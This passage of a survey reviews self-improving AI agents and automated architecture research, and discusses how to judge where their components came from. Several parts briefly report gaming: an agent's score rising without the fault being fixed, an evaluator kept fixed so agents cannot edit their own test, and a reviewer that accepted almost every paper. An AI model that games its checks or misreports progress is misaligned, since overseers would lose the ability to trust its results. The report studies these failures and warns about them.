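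Few of these changes would surprise someone who builds coding agents. Text editors have had find-and-replace and undo for decades, and SWE-agent already had hand-written tools for viewing and editing code. Zhang and colleagues list self-reflection, in which a model reviews its earlier attempts, among the building blocks people were already using.

People had also marked two of the gaps in the starting program, which made them much easier for the DGM to notice. The description of the supplied editing tool ended with the words "No partial/line-range edits or partial viewing are supported." The agent deleted that sentence and added the missing functions. In the code that calls the model, a comment labelled the case where the conversation exceeds the model's limit, but the line that should have handled it did nothing. The agent wrote the missing code.

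The selection of the best solution, seemingly the most sophisticated feature, is a borderline case, much like the script that wrapped Open Library's MARC decoder. The agent wrote the loop that generates candidate solutions and passes them along. But `score_tie_breaker`, the function that uses a second model call to judge between them, was already in the file, as were the functions for finding and running tests.

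The patch check is a clearer case of construction. A patch is a list of changes to a project's files, and some attempts had ended with an empty patch or one that changed only the tests. The agent wrote a function of about 35 lines, `is_patch_valid`, that extracts the names of the changed files and checks whether any of them are not test files. The main loop calls it after every attempt. The function meets all three conditions of the criterion because it wasn't among the supplied parts, it works as a unit, and the agent uses it on tasks that weren't involved in writing it.

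The function misses some test files because it recognises one only if the whole path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends in `_test.py`. It therefore counts a file such as `package/tests/test_io.py` as source code, and a patch that changes only that file passes the check. None of the five tests the agent wrote for the function includes a test file in a nested folder.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

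The DGM favours parents that score well, on the assumption that good coders are good self-improvers. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from 2025, drops this assumption. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it scores each agent by pooling the results of that agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. This measure, clade metaproductivity, is meant to show how promising the agent is as an ancestor.

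Suppose one agent solves 30 of 60 tasks, and its two children solve 18 and 12. Another solves 24, and its two children solve 33 and 36. The DGM's formula makes the first agent nearly twice as likely as the second to be the next parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would strongly favour the second, because it pools results over each agent's clade (the agent and its descendants). The second agent's clade has solved 93 of 180 tasks, or 52%, compared with 60 of 180, or 33%, for the first.

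The system chooses a clade by Thompson sampling, which balances promising options against uncertain ones. For each clade, it draws a random success rate from the range that the clade's results make plausible, then picks the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so the system still picks it sometimes.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew every agent's true clade metaproductivity could imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. That value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so a real system has to estimate it from the descendants it has already made. The theorem explains why measuring ancestry is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimates are good.

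Later systems vary other parts of the loop. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), Group-Evolving Agents combine changes from different branches of the family tree, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer that gives the coding agent feedback on each task before the full benchmark run. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents a system that compares how several agents handled the same task and uses the differences to guide the next edit.

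### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the DGM, the agent can rewrite its tools and its loop, but not the prompt that asks o1 what to improve, which people wrote for coding. An agent that reviews scientific papers might get better at reviewing without getting better at editing its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole improvement procedure inside the editable program. A hyperagent consists of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The system keeps the archive but drops the diagnosis step. The first meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier agents and the number of rounds left, and its central instruction is to modify any part of the codebase.

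This freedom made little difference on coding. The best hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain of 18.3 points, while the original DGM gained 16.5 points and finished higher, at 30.7%. The hyperagents began with an editing tool that could already view chosen lines, replace and insert text, and undo edits, functions the DGM had to write for itself.

The difference appeared outside coding. In one task, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. In another, it wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour during training. The system practised on making the robot walk forward and was finally tested on making the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs.

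| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with a prompt that people adapted to the task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper review make the gain look larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored nothing because its answers were in the wrong format. In a note for its successors, one hyperagent recorded that a version that accepted 94% of papers was 52% accurate. An agent could therefore get about half the papers right by answering "accept" almost every time in the right format, so the rise from 52% to 71% is a better measure of what the system learned about reviewing.

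Hyperagents also did not outperform the DGM whose prompt people had adapted by a statistically significant margin. The result supports the more limited claim that the system can adapt itself to new kinds of tasks, which engineers would otherwise have to do for each one.

#### What the improvers built

Some of the new parts belonged to the improvement procedure itself. One hyperagent wrote a `PerformanceTracker` class that saves each generation's score to a file and compares the average of the last five scores with that of the five before. Another addition stored written notes. One note recorded that the latest change had overcorrected and made the reviewer accept nearly everything, and the next contained stricter rules to fix this.

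Engineers have long kept score logs and notes of this kind, but the starting hyperagent had neither, so both count as constructed components under the criterion. They also help the system build other components. Zhang and colleagues report that later generations consulted the notes when they made further changes.

To test whether such parts help with an unfamiliar kind of task, Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from the paper and robot runs to grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. They froze the meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds. The original meta agent made no progress, with a median score of 0.0. The evolved hyperagents also started from 0.0 but reached 0.630.

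Moving only the evolved meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, while moving only the task agent gave 0.100. This is good evidence that the improvement procedure had become better in general, though part of the gain again came from putting the answers in the required format.

The head start mattered less over a longer run. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, the evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and fresh ones 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

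### What the systems cannot rewrite

Every one of these systems leaves something outside its own reach.

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software, including the proof searcher | The hardware, and the supplied axioms and utility function that must justify its first rewrite |
| Meta Agent Search | The agents it generates | The meta agent, the model's weights, the benchmark and the search loop |
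| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's tools, prompts and control flow | The model's weights, the benchmark, the diagnosis prompt, and the rules for the archive and for choosing parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent's scaffold | The same kinds of parts, with a different rule for choosing parents |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The model's weights, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents |

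Zhang and colleagues prevented the system from editing its evaluator, partly for safety, because a system that can edit its own test can raise its score without improving. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In a side experiment with the DGM, an agent's score rose even though it hadn't fixed the fault it was meant to fix.

The fixed weights probably limit performance the most. In the tests of Live-SWE-agent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified with only a shell. Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM's best agent with older models on a smaller set of tasks, and it never scored above 59.5%. They suggest that an agent could also rewrite the script that trains its foundation model, but they left this for later work because training takes so much computing.

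## How AI systems design new network architectures and training methods

The foundation model inside an agent comes from a program that defines the network's layers and the training procedure that sets their weights. A system that can edit this program can write a new kind of layer or learning rule, which a search over a fixed list of options cannot do.

Designs are also harder to judge when a system can write its own code. New code may crash, run very slowly, or get a misleadingly high score. For example, a language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, so a layer that accidentally gives it access to that word will get excellent scores but be useless. Random search is the usual baseline when a system chooses from a fixed menu of options, but it helps little here because random code almost never runs. And a system that is allowed to rewrite anything can still spend all its time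 configuring existing settings, such as learning rates and batch sizes.

### From arithmetic to edited programs

AutoML-Zero, which Real, Liang, So and Le published in 2020, evolved learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations instead of choosing among methods that people had already written. At this level of detail, a learning rule for a simple linear model needs only five operations. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results to get a prediction, subtracts the prediction from the correct answer, multiplies this error by a small step size, multiplies the inputs by that number, and adds the result to the weights.

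A search that picks from 60 operations has about 780 million possible sequences of five, before it decides which numbers each operation should act on. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AI4AI-Bench* that AutoML-Zero and related projects used small search spaces and short test tasks. One of those projects searched over symbolic programs and discovered Lion, a rule for turning a network's errors into changes to its weights.

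AutoML-Zero picked one operation at a time from a supplied set, so at the level of operations, its algorithms are permitted arrangements of existing parts. Someone who normally picks a ready-made learning rule could consider the same algorithm a new part.

AlphaEvolve (2025) works on ordinary program code. A language model reads a program and proposes an edit, the system runs the edited version, and an automatic evaluator scores it. Programs that score well become the starting points for further edits. The loop resembles genetic programming, with a language model in place of random mutation. According to *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), AlphaEvolve targeted algorithms and infrastructure rather than complete training procedures. Other systems have since applied much the same loop to neural network code.

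### ASI-Arch

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such system, ASI-Arch, discovered 105 state-of-the-art architectures in 1,773 experiments. An earlier version of the paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat a Go champion.

The architectures are all forms of linear attention. In standard attention, a language model compares each new word with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size, usually a matrix, and updates it with each word. The baseline, DeltaNet, looks up what its summary already holds for a word and then stores only the correction.

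Each round of ASI-Arch begins with a parent design drawn from the ten best so far, plus four lower-ranked designs as examples. The system also retrieves three of about 150 notes summarising roughly 100 papers on linear attention. A language model uses this material to propose a change, explain it and write the code in one pass. The system then uses other model calls to reject proposals that repeat earlier ones and to check the code for faults, such as giving the new design access to future words.

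Next, the system trains a small network with the new design. A debugging agent repairs code that crashes, and an automatic monitor stops any run that is more than twice as slow as the baseline. The system also discards designs whose training error falls more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because those networks probably had access to the answers they were supposed to predict. A design's fitness is the average of a score for training error, a score for benchmark results, and a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance. Finally, the system calls a language model again to compare the design with related designs and record what seems to have helped, for use in later rounds.

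| Stage | Parameters | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| Verification | 340 million | About 150 | 105 counted as state of the art |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 5 | The best scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet |

#### Where the ideas came from

Xu and colleagues asked a language model to trace each component of each design to one of three sources: the notes on published papers, the system's own earlier experiments, or a new idea.

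| Source of the components | 105 best designs | All other designs |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 48.6% | 51.9% |
| Earlier experiments | 44.8% | 37.7% |
| New ideas | 6.6% | 10.4% |

The best designs had a smaller share of new ideas than the rest. They mostly combined convolutions with gates, which control how much of a signal passes through, and rarely used exotic mechanisms such as those inspired by physics. Xu and colleagues consider this sensible in a specialised field. The percentages are rough because a language model assigned them, and the "earlier experiments" category could include both minor adjustments and real discoveries.

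The design that did best in the final test, FusionGatedFIRNet, sends information along local and global paths at once. Each path has its own gate, and each attention head can adjust how long it retains information. An expert would recognise all of these pieces. But the layer as a whole was not in the inventory, and other code can call it as one unit, so it can count as a constructed component, like the archive's binary parser. ASI-Arch ran on existing models, mainly OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and did not add any of the new layers to them.

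#### What the 105 designs are worth

"State of the art" here refers to Xu and colleagues' own tests of networks with 340 million parameters, trained on only 1 billion tokens of text. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports the same 1,773 rounds, makes the weaker claim that 105 designs surpassed the DeltaNet baseline. That baseline was not hard to beat, since 76% of the small networks beat it.

Xu and colleagues also argue that discoveries grow steadily with computing power, because the number of designs that beat DeltaNet rose in nearly a straight line. But that threshold never rose, and most new designs were variations on ones that had already passed it, so the count would keep rising even if the best design had stopped improving. Their better evidence is that training error and benchmark scores among the top 50 designs continued to improve late in the run.

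In the final and most demanding test, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.07 to 0.97 points on average accuracy, while Mamba2, a strong human-designed architecture, beat DeltaNet by 0.34. The paper's claim of nearly three times Mamba2's gain is correct for the best finalist, but the weakest gained less than Mamba2. The finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search and 0.29 on six new ones, which suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the first set.

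The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. In the time the fastest finalist takes to train, DeltaNet could be trained on about 21% more text, which might close some of the gap in scores. Xu and colleagues trained the finalists on a fixed 15 billion tokens, so the scores don't reflect the differences in speed and memory.

Some evidence suggests that ASI-Arch learned something general about these networks. It turned the patterns in its 105 designs into rules and applied them to three other families of architecture. The selected variants gained 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2.

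### A team of sixteen agents

In a later study, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) accounted for computation and training time from the start. They gave every candidate design the same amount of computation, so designs that needed more computation per token trained on less text. They also rejected any design that took at least 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2.

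The team consisted of sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile from a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. Each agent kept private notes and could read the others' results. A selection rule favoured agents whose recent ideas had set new records, but still allowed for the selection of agents that had been tried less often. In 80 rounds, the team trained 63 designs with about 150 million parameters each.

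The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, has a second memory beside the usual matrix, a vector that contributes the same information to every query. Suppose the network should return 12 for one query and 8 for another. The vector can store the shared 10, so the matrix only has to store the differences, +2 and −2. When the network makes an error, it corrects the vector first and uses the matrix for whatever error remains.

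The agents reached this design in steps. One added the vector, building on a published idea. Others adjusted how the network addresses the two memories and scaled the corrections. A version that updated the matrix before the vector was better at predicting text but worse at reasoning and retrieval. An agent with a background in predictive representations noticed the trade-off and reversed the order.

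Liu and colleagues then trained the design at 1.3 billion parameters.

| Measure | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (error in predicting text, lower is better) | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA (lower is better) | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Finding facts planted in a text | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Retrieval from real texts | 32.52% | 33.41% |

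The new design did better in every row. The margins are small, but the comparison used equal compute and networks nearly nine times the size of those in the search, which makes them more convincing than ASI-Arch's. The scores from the search were less reliable. Accuracy rose from 28.91% to 50.00% on the quick retrieval test that guided the agents, but only from 25.79% to 29.76% on the full test at the same network size.

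In further searches, Liu and colleagues removed one feature of the team at a time. On a scale where the baseline scores 0, the full team's best design scored 1.04. The best score fell to 0.54 without the profiles, 0.56 without private notes and 0.76 when the agents took equal turns. Each figure is the best result of one search, so a single lucky proposal could account for much of the difference.

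The largest models in both ASI-Arch and this study have 1.3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the designs would be useful in a large released model.

### One agent and a hundred experiments

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave the whole research job to a single agent and published a log of what it tried. The agent's task was to improve a vision transformer that classifies images. Such models normally use attention to compare different places in an image, but this one could only compare channels, the grids of numbers in which a network records features such as edges. Safdar and Saadeldin chose the problem partly because most published recipes are for the normal kind of attention, so the agent couldn't simply copy one.

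The agent worked on one experiment at a time. It read its log, proposed a single change with reasons, edited the settings or code, submitted a training job and ended its turn. When the job finished, a script prompted the agent to record the result. The agent kept the change if accuracy beat the current best and reversed it otherwise. The work took about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours.

| Phase | Image collection | Experiments in the log | Accuracy at start and end | Share of changes kept |
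|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 42 | 69.67% to 95.10% | 36% |
| 1b | CIFAR-10 | 21 | 95.10% to 96.59% | 38% |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 | 31 | 81.34% to 83.37% | 32% |
| 3 | ImageNet-1K | 17 | 77.65% to 77.91% | 12% |

#### One early change and a long plateau

The first experiment raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.41 points, 79.5% of the agent's total gain on that dataset. It added a feedforward sublayer, a small network that processes the output of each attention step and is standard in transformers. The change is logged as a configuration setting, so the code for the sublayer must already have been in the project, and the agent switched it on.

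Most of the agent's other gains on CIFAR-10 also came from changing settings. Across all the changes it kept, settings account for 25.67 of the 26.92 points gained, and changes to code account for 1.25, or just under 5%.

After 13 experiments, progress almost stopped. The agent kept only six of the next 29 changes, and these raised accuracy by an average of 0.17 points. One raised it by 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000. Safdar and Saadeldin observe that the agent went on proposing plausible settings without recognising that it had exhausted them.

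Progress resumed when people gave the agent access to research papers and code repositories, let it change the code, and required it to cite a source for each idea or label it as its own extrapolation. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and the agent kept eight of the next 21 changes. The most useful of these added classifiers partway through the network, which give its earlier layers a more direct training signal.

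Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the range of permitted actions mattered more than the model's ability, which had not changed. That is plausible, but they altered the tools, permissions and instructions together, so it is unclear from this run which one helped. The recovery was also modest, adding 1.49 points in total. Each successful change added 0.19 points on average, about the same as on the plateau.

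#### What people decided

The paper lists every human intervention.

| When | What people did |
|---|---|
| Start of phase 1 | Set the research question, constraints, budget and working procedure |
| During phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job |
| Between phases 1 and 1b | Gave access to papers, required sources and permitted changes to code |
| Between phases 1b and 2 | Allowed a larger network, set a harder dataset and told the agent to retune its training settings |
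| During phase 2 | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural ideas ahead of new settings |
| During phase 2 | Made the agent read its full log each session and introduced a summary document |
| Between phases 2 and 3 | Required bold structural ideas and a novelty check, and listed five example directions |
| Start of phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet-1K |
| End of phase 3 | Stopped the work |

Safdar and Saadeldin call these interventions strategic and credit the agent with all the tactical decisions, such as which experiment to run and what code to write. This fairly describes the daily work, but several of the interventions strongly influenced what the agent designed. People noticed the plateaus and decided when the agent should stop adjusting settings.

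The five directions listed in the brief influenced the agent most: extra stages that compress the image heavily, low-rank attention (which does its comparisons with smaller matrices), attention to only the most relevant channels, a mixture of attention within groups and across all channels, and linear or state-space methods. The brief described the list as illustrative, yet the agent's phase 3 experiments included adaptations of all five. The agent had ignored two of them, attention to only the most relevant channels and linear or state-space methods, when they appeared in an earlier brief.

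Both changes the agent kept in phase 3 used Linformer, a low-rank method from 2020. For the final design, people had suggested the general direction, a published paper supplied the mechanism, and the agent adapted that mechanism to channel attention. The adapted layer is a new component for this classifier. It raised accuracy by 0.26 points over the phase's starting network, but the number of parameters also grew by 20%, which may explain some of the gain.

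#### Known results and a reversed habit

The agent arrived at several findings that researchers had already established. For example, it found that a deeper network does better than a wider one with the same number of parameters, and that randomly skipping layers during training hurts a network that has not yet learned enough. It made some of these findings before it had access to papers, but its foundation model may have learned them in training. Safdar and Saadeldin leave open whether the agent worked them out or repeated them.

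The agent also departed from the usual transformer design, which splits attention into several heads that work in parallel. It tried this twice with channel attention and lost 1.13 and 0.36 points, so it kept a single head. Its explanation was that splitting the image positions among heads leaves each head with too little information to compare channels. Safdar and Saadeldin present this as a case of the agent following evidence rather than habit, though they also say that XCiT, an earlier channel-attention network, made the same choice for the same reason.

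The agent was slower to question its own results. Blending pairs of training images had lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the agent turned blending off, and that setting carried over to CIFAR-100. Turning blending back on for CIFAR-100 raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent retested such decisions only after people told it to.

#### How the procedure limited the search

The agent always built on the current best design, because the procedure kept a change only if it immediately improved the design. The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse when it too always edited its best agent so far. Safdar and Saadeldin think the procedure caused most, but not all, of the agent's caution. After a bold idea failed, the agent made several safe proposals in a row even when it was free to be bold. Late in phase 3, it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another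 variation on the same low-rank layer.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbor, a system that avoids this restriction. Arbor keeps competing ideas in a tree, records what it learned from each experiment, and can return to an earlier branch. On six research tasks, its average relative gain was more than 2.5 times that of the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code. These tasks did not include Safdar and Saadeldin's, so it is unclear whether a tree would have ended the plateau there.

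The case study covers one run of one agent on one problem, with no human researcher doing the same task for comparison. Safdar and Saadeldin expect the pattern of early gains followed by a plateau to appear elsewhere, but a second run could easily end with a different design. They also did not repeat the training for every change the agent kept, so gains of a few hundredths of a point may be chance, though the jump of 21.41 points is far too large to be.

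### Specialist agents and training recipes

Ning and colleagues studied the whole training recipe, which includes the architecture, data, learning schedule and low-level code. They divided each recipe among agents with different specialties, which ran without human intervention. An evaluator outside the agents' control measured every attempt.

| Task | Specialists | Trials | Starting result | Best result |
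|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: compress text with a model of at most 16 MB | 10 | 900 | 1.0810 bits per byte | 1.0722 |
| NanoChat-D12: train a small language model within a fixed budget | 5 | 200 | 0.1618 on the CORE benchmark | 0.2244 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96: reach 96% accuracy quickly | 5 | 97 | 26.36 seconds | 25.15 seconds |

The agents improved all three recipes, by 0.81%, 38.7% and 4.59%. Only 45 of the 1,197 trials set a new best result. Ning and colleagues counted 157 trials, or 13.1%, as attempts to change the architecture. They consider this a minimum, because agents with other specialties sometimes rewrote a program's structure too.

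One such gain came in the language-model task, where an agent that specialised in systems found that some attention layers were using a slow routine. It changed the pattern of layers so that they could use a faster one, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text. The faster routine already existed, so the agent chose a better part and rearranged the program around it. Ning and colleagues state that their agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as structurally new as the original Transformer.

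They also compared four ways of organising the work over 200 trials of Parameter Golf.

| Organisation | Gain over the starting recipe | New best results |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | 0.73% | 16 |
| Ten agents without specialties | 0.60% | 10 |
| One agent | 0.52% | 14 |
| Agents that could not see earlier trials | 0.33% | 3 |

Hiding the earlier trials more than halved the gain. The advantage of specialists over general agents is much smaller, and one run of each version isn't enough to establish it.

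### Can agents design a better learning algorithm?

Chi and colleagues built AI4AI-Bench to test how well agents can improve training algorithms. Each of its ten tasks is a research project with a working training algorithm, in areas such as reinforcement learning, image generation and pruning, which removes weights from a finished network. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm and can check its ideas with a quick test. It submits only its source code, which the evaluators run from scratch for up to 12 hours. They then score the resulting model with a test the agent had no access to.

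The ten tasks use different measures, so Chi and colleagues convert the results to a common scale. A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the project's original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. In the pruning task, for example, the original algorithm has a perplexity of 53.4 and the ideal is 1. On a logarithmic scale, reducing the perplexity to 16.2 covers about 30% of the distance to the ideal, which gives a score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.37.

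The average score across 290 attempts by six AI systems was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250. Agents often failed to match the algorithm they started with, and 124 attempts scored below 0.1.

A language model then sorted the submitted changes by what they affected. Of the 263 submissions it could classify, 141 changed only how the run was carried out, such as its length, learning rate or choice of saved model. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for instance through a different measure of error, update rule or source of training examples. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems changed the learning method more often, so those changes may not have caused the higher scores. Agents on the highest reasoning setting changed it in 64% of submissions, compared with 8% on the lowest.

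Chi and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which a code-writing agent lost to classical tuning methods.

The largest successes came from replacing the supplied method with a different kind of method. In one task, the original algorithm used reinforcement learning to train a language model to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and the model solved 17% of the test puzzles. Some agents instead generated puzzles, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to imitate those moves, and their models solved all of the test puzzles. Imitation learning is a long-established technique, but the project had no code for it, so the agents wrote both the training procedure and the solver that produced the examples.

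In another task, an agent had to combine 72 image models into one by averaging their weights. It first wrote a program that loaded all 72 into GPU memory and could test a combination in 0.38 seconds, compared with about 190 seconds for the supplied method. It then compared five ways of combining the models. Two tied for best, at about 70% accuracy on the quick test. One of them was greedy selection, an already known method that adds models one at a time.

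## Testing where a new component came from

The agent that combined 72 image models by greedy selection may have learned the method in training, found it in a package on the machine, or worked it out from the test scores. The finished code could look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a judge has to establish where the component's code and ideas came from. Much of the evidence disappears unless someone collects it before and during the run.

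### Before, during and after the run

The judge starts by listing everything the agent can reach and saving a copy. For the archive's agent, the list would include the four parsers and their settings, the prompts, the notes in memory, the project files and every software package on the machine. It should also give the version of the foundation model and the date its training data ends. Project folders are easy to overlook. Open Library's MARC decoder was in one, and a judge who left it off the list could have mistaken the agent's wrapper for a new parser. An agent with internet access can install any public package, so the judge should either turn access off or add whatever the agent downloads to the list.

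The judge also logs every human hint, word for word. Some hints come before the run, such as the five directions in the brief for Safdar and Saadeldin's agent. Others are passing remarks. Suppose the archivist remarks that the readings in the binary file look like differences, and the agent then writes a parser that adds up differences. The archivist supplied the key idea, even though the agent wrote the code. Repeating the run a few times without the remark would show how much it mattered.

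After the run, the judge searches for the finished component in the inventory, in public code and papers, and in the model's memory. The public search should use the name of the instrument and a description of what the parser does, because the agent could have given its parser any name. To test the model's memory, the judge opens a new session with the same model, provides no files or notes, and asks several times for a parser for that instrument. If any of the resulting parsers can read the files, the format was already in the model's memory. If none can, recall is less likely but still possible, since a model may recall a format only when its input includes the first bytes of a file.

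When the training data is public, the judge can search it directly. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study of how models handle made-up language rules, reports a search of eight large training corpora for 19 strings from its prompts and answers. The matches seemed to come from unrelated contexts. The researchers also used an n-gram model, which predicts the next word by counting what follows the same few words in a corpus. It predicted part of the right answer for only one of 12 prompt variants. The researchers concede that such checks can't prove a model never saw the rules.

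### Matching by function

A search for matching text fails when someone changes the words. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes a research plan in which a language model proposed building a "resonance graph". A published paper had already used the same object under its usual name, a weighted adjacency matrix, which is a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. The plan's other steps also matched the earlier paper one for one, and that paper's authors confirmed the match.

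Code is just as easy to disguise. If the agent renames the variables in a public parser and changes the order of its functions, few lines will still match the original. The judge can instead run both parsers on the same files and compare the records they return.

Identical results on intact files show that an equivalent parser already existed, but not that the agent copied it, because any two correct parsers will agree on those files. Matching arbitrary choices are better evidence of copying. Suppose the format doesn't specify what to do when a record breaks off halfway, and both parsers fill the gap with −7,311. Two programmers working separately would hardly ever choose the same number. Shared mistakes are good evidence for the same reason, so the tests should include damaged and unusual files.

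### New to the inventory, the training data or the world

A search may find that a component is new in one sense and old in another. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, made a similar distinction about people. In *Creativity in a nutshell*, she calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if as far as we know nobody else has had it. Someone who unknowingly comes up with one of Shakespeare's images has been P-creative. But Boden would hesitate to say so if a friend had encouraged the person to speak that way and mentioned some of the key ideas. This is a good reason to log any hints a system receives.

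A component can be new to an AI system's inventory without being P-creative, because the foundation model may have learned the idea in training. A judge therefore needs three categories.

| The component is new to | How to check | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory | Compare it with the list made before the run | The system constructed a component |
| The training data | Search the data, test the model's recall, or use material the model can't have seen | The system worked out the idea for itself |
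| The world | Search code and papers by function, and ask experts to look for sources | The system invented or discovered something |

A claim of construction needs only the first, so the archive's binary parser would still count as constructed even if the model had seen an equivalent one in training. If the recall test shows that the model can recite the parser, the judge should say so in the verdict, because the agent then deserves little credit for the design.

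The categories are not cumulative. For example, a private parser in the archive's own folder may be absent from the model's training data but still be part of the inventory. If the agent only found and used that parser, it didn't construct anything.

Boden's work supports giving priority to the weaker kinds of newness. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, she treats P-creativity as more fundamental, with H-creativity as a special case, and recommends that AI research concentrate on P-creativity. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), she also advises asking how creative an idea is and in which ways, instead of whether it is creative. A provenance report can follow this advice by giving a separate finding for each row of the table.

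### How often experts find a source

Gupta and Pruthi tested whether research plans written by language models were original. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, experts had rated such plans as more novel than human ones, but nobody had asked them to look for sources. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 specialists in language technology to assume the plans were copied and look for the sources.

The specialists examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using Si and colleagues' method, and the other 14 were examples that earlier studies had published to show what their systems could do. The specialists scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the document's method matched one or two earlier papers step for step, and a 4 meant that it took a significant part of its method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked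 the source papers' authors to confirm every score of 4 or 5.

The authors confirmed that 12 of the documents, or 24%, were copies. The total rises to 18, or 36%, if it includes cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors. The specialists judged two documents completely original. The published examples did no better than the new plans, with 5 of the 14 confirmed as copies, compared with 7 of the 36 new plans.

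Specialists who expect plagiarism may see it too readily, and in four cases the researchers who wrote the source papers lowered a score by two points or more. The confirmed figure includes these corrections. More seriously, nobody examined human research plans in the same way, so the study can't show that models copy more than people do. The study also covered plans in only one field, written by a model from 2024, and the rate for working code could be quite different.

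The results are more damaging for automatic checks. The system that generated the plans had a filter that searched for similar papers, but the filter removed only about 1% of the plans. To find out which step of checking was weak, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as disguised research plans. Given both a plan and its source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to find the source through an academic search engine, they caught 51.3% and 68.5%, respectively. OpenScholar, a research search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies they were given. Finding the right paper is therefore harder than recognising the match, so an empty search result does not prove that a plan is original.

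#### Follow-ups from 2026

Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, wanted to know whether more elaborate systems avoid copying. Six experts gave 30 ratings to plans from five systems. Google Co-Scientist, in which several agents criticise one another's ideas, and a Gemini 3 Pro system that reads many abstracts at once each averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty. A system that only revised its own drafts averaged 2.17. Saraogi and colleagues take the high ratings as evidence that better workflows reduce copying. But they did not search for sources, and Gupta and Pruthi's main finding was that experts who rate novelty without such a search can miss a copy.

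*IdeaTaste* (2026) provides part of the missing human comparison. It used an automatic judge to measure how much of each document's problem, motivation, approach and plan appeared in earlier papers. On average, proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash overlapped less with earlier papers than did 1,136 human papers from 2026. The researchers warn that lower overlap doesn't make the proposals more original, since human groups often publish continuations of their own work. Even with a low average, a minority of the proposals could still be close copies, which Gupta and Pruthi were looking for.

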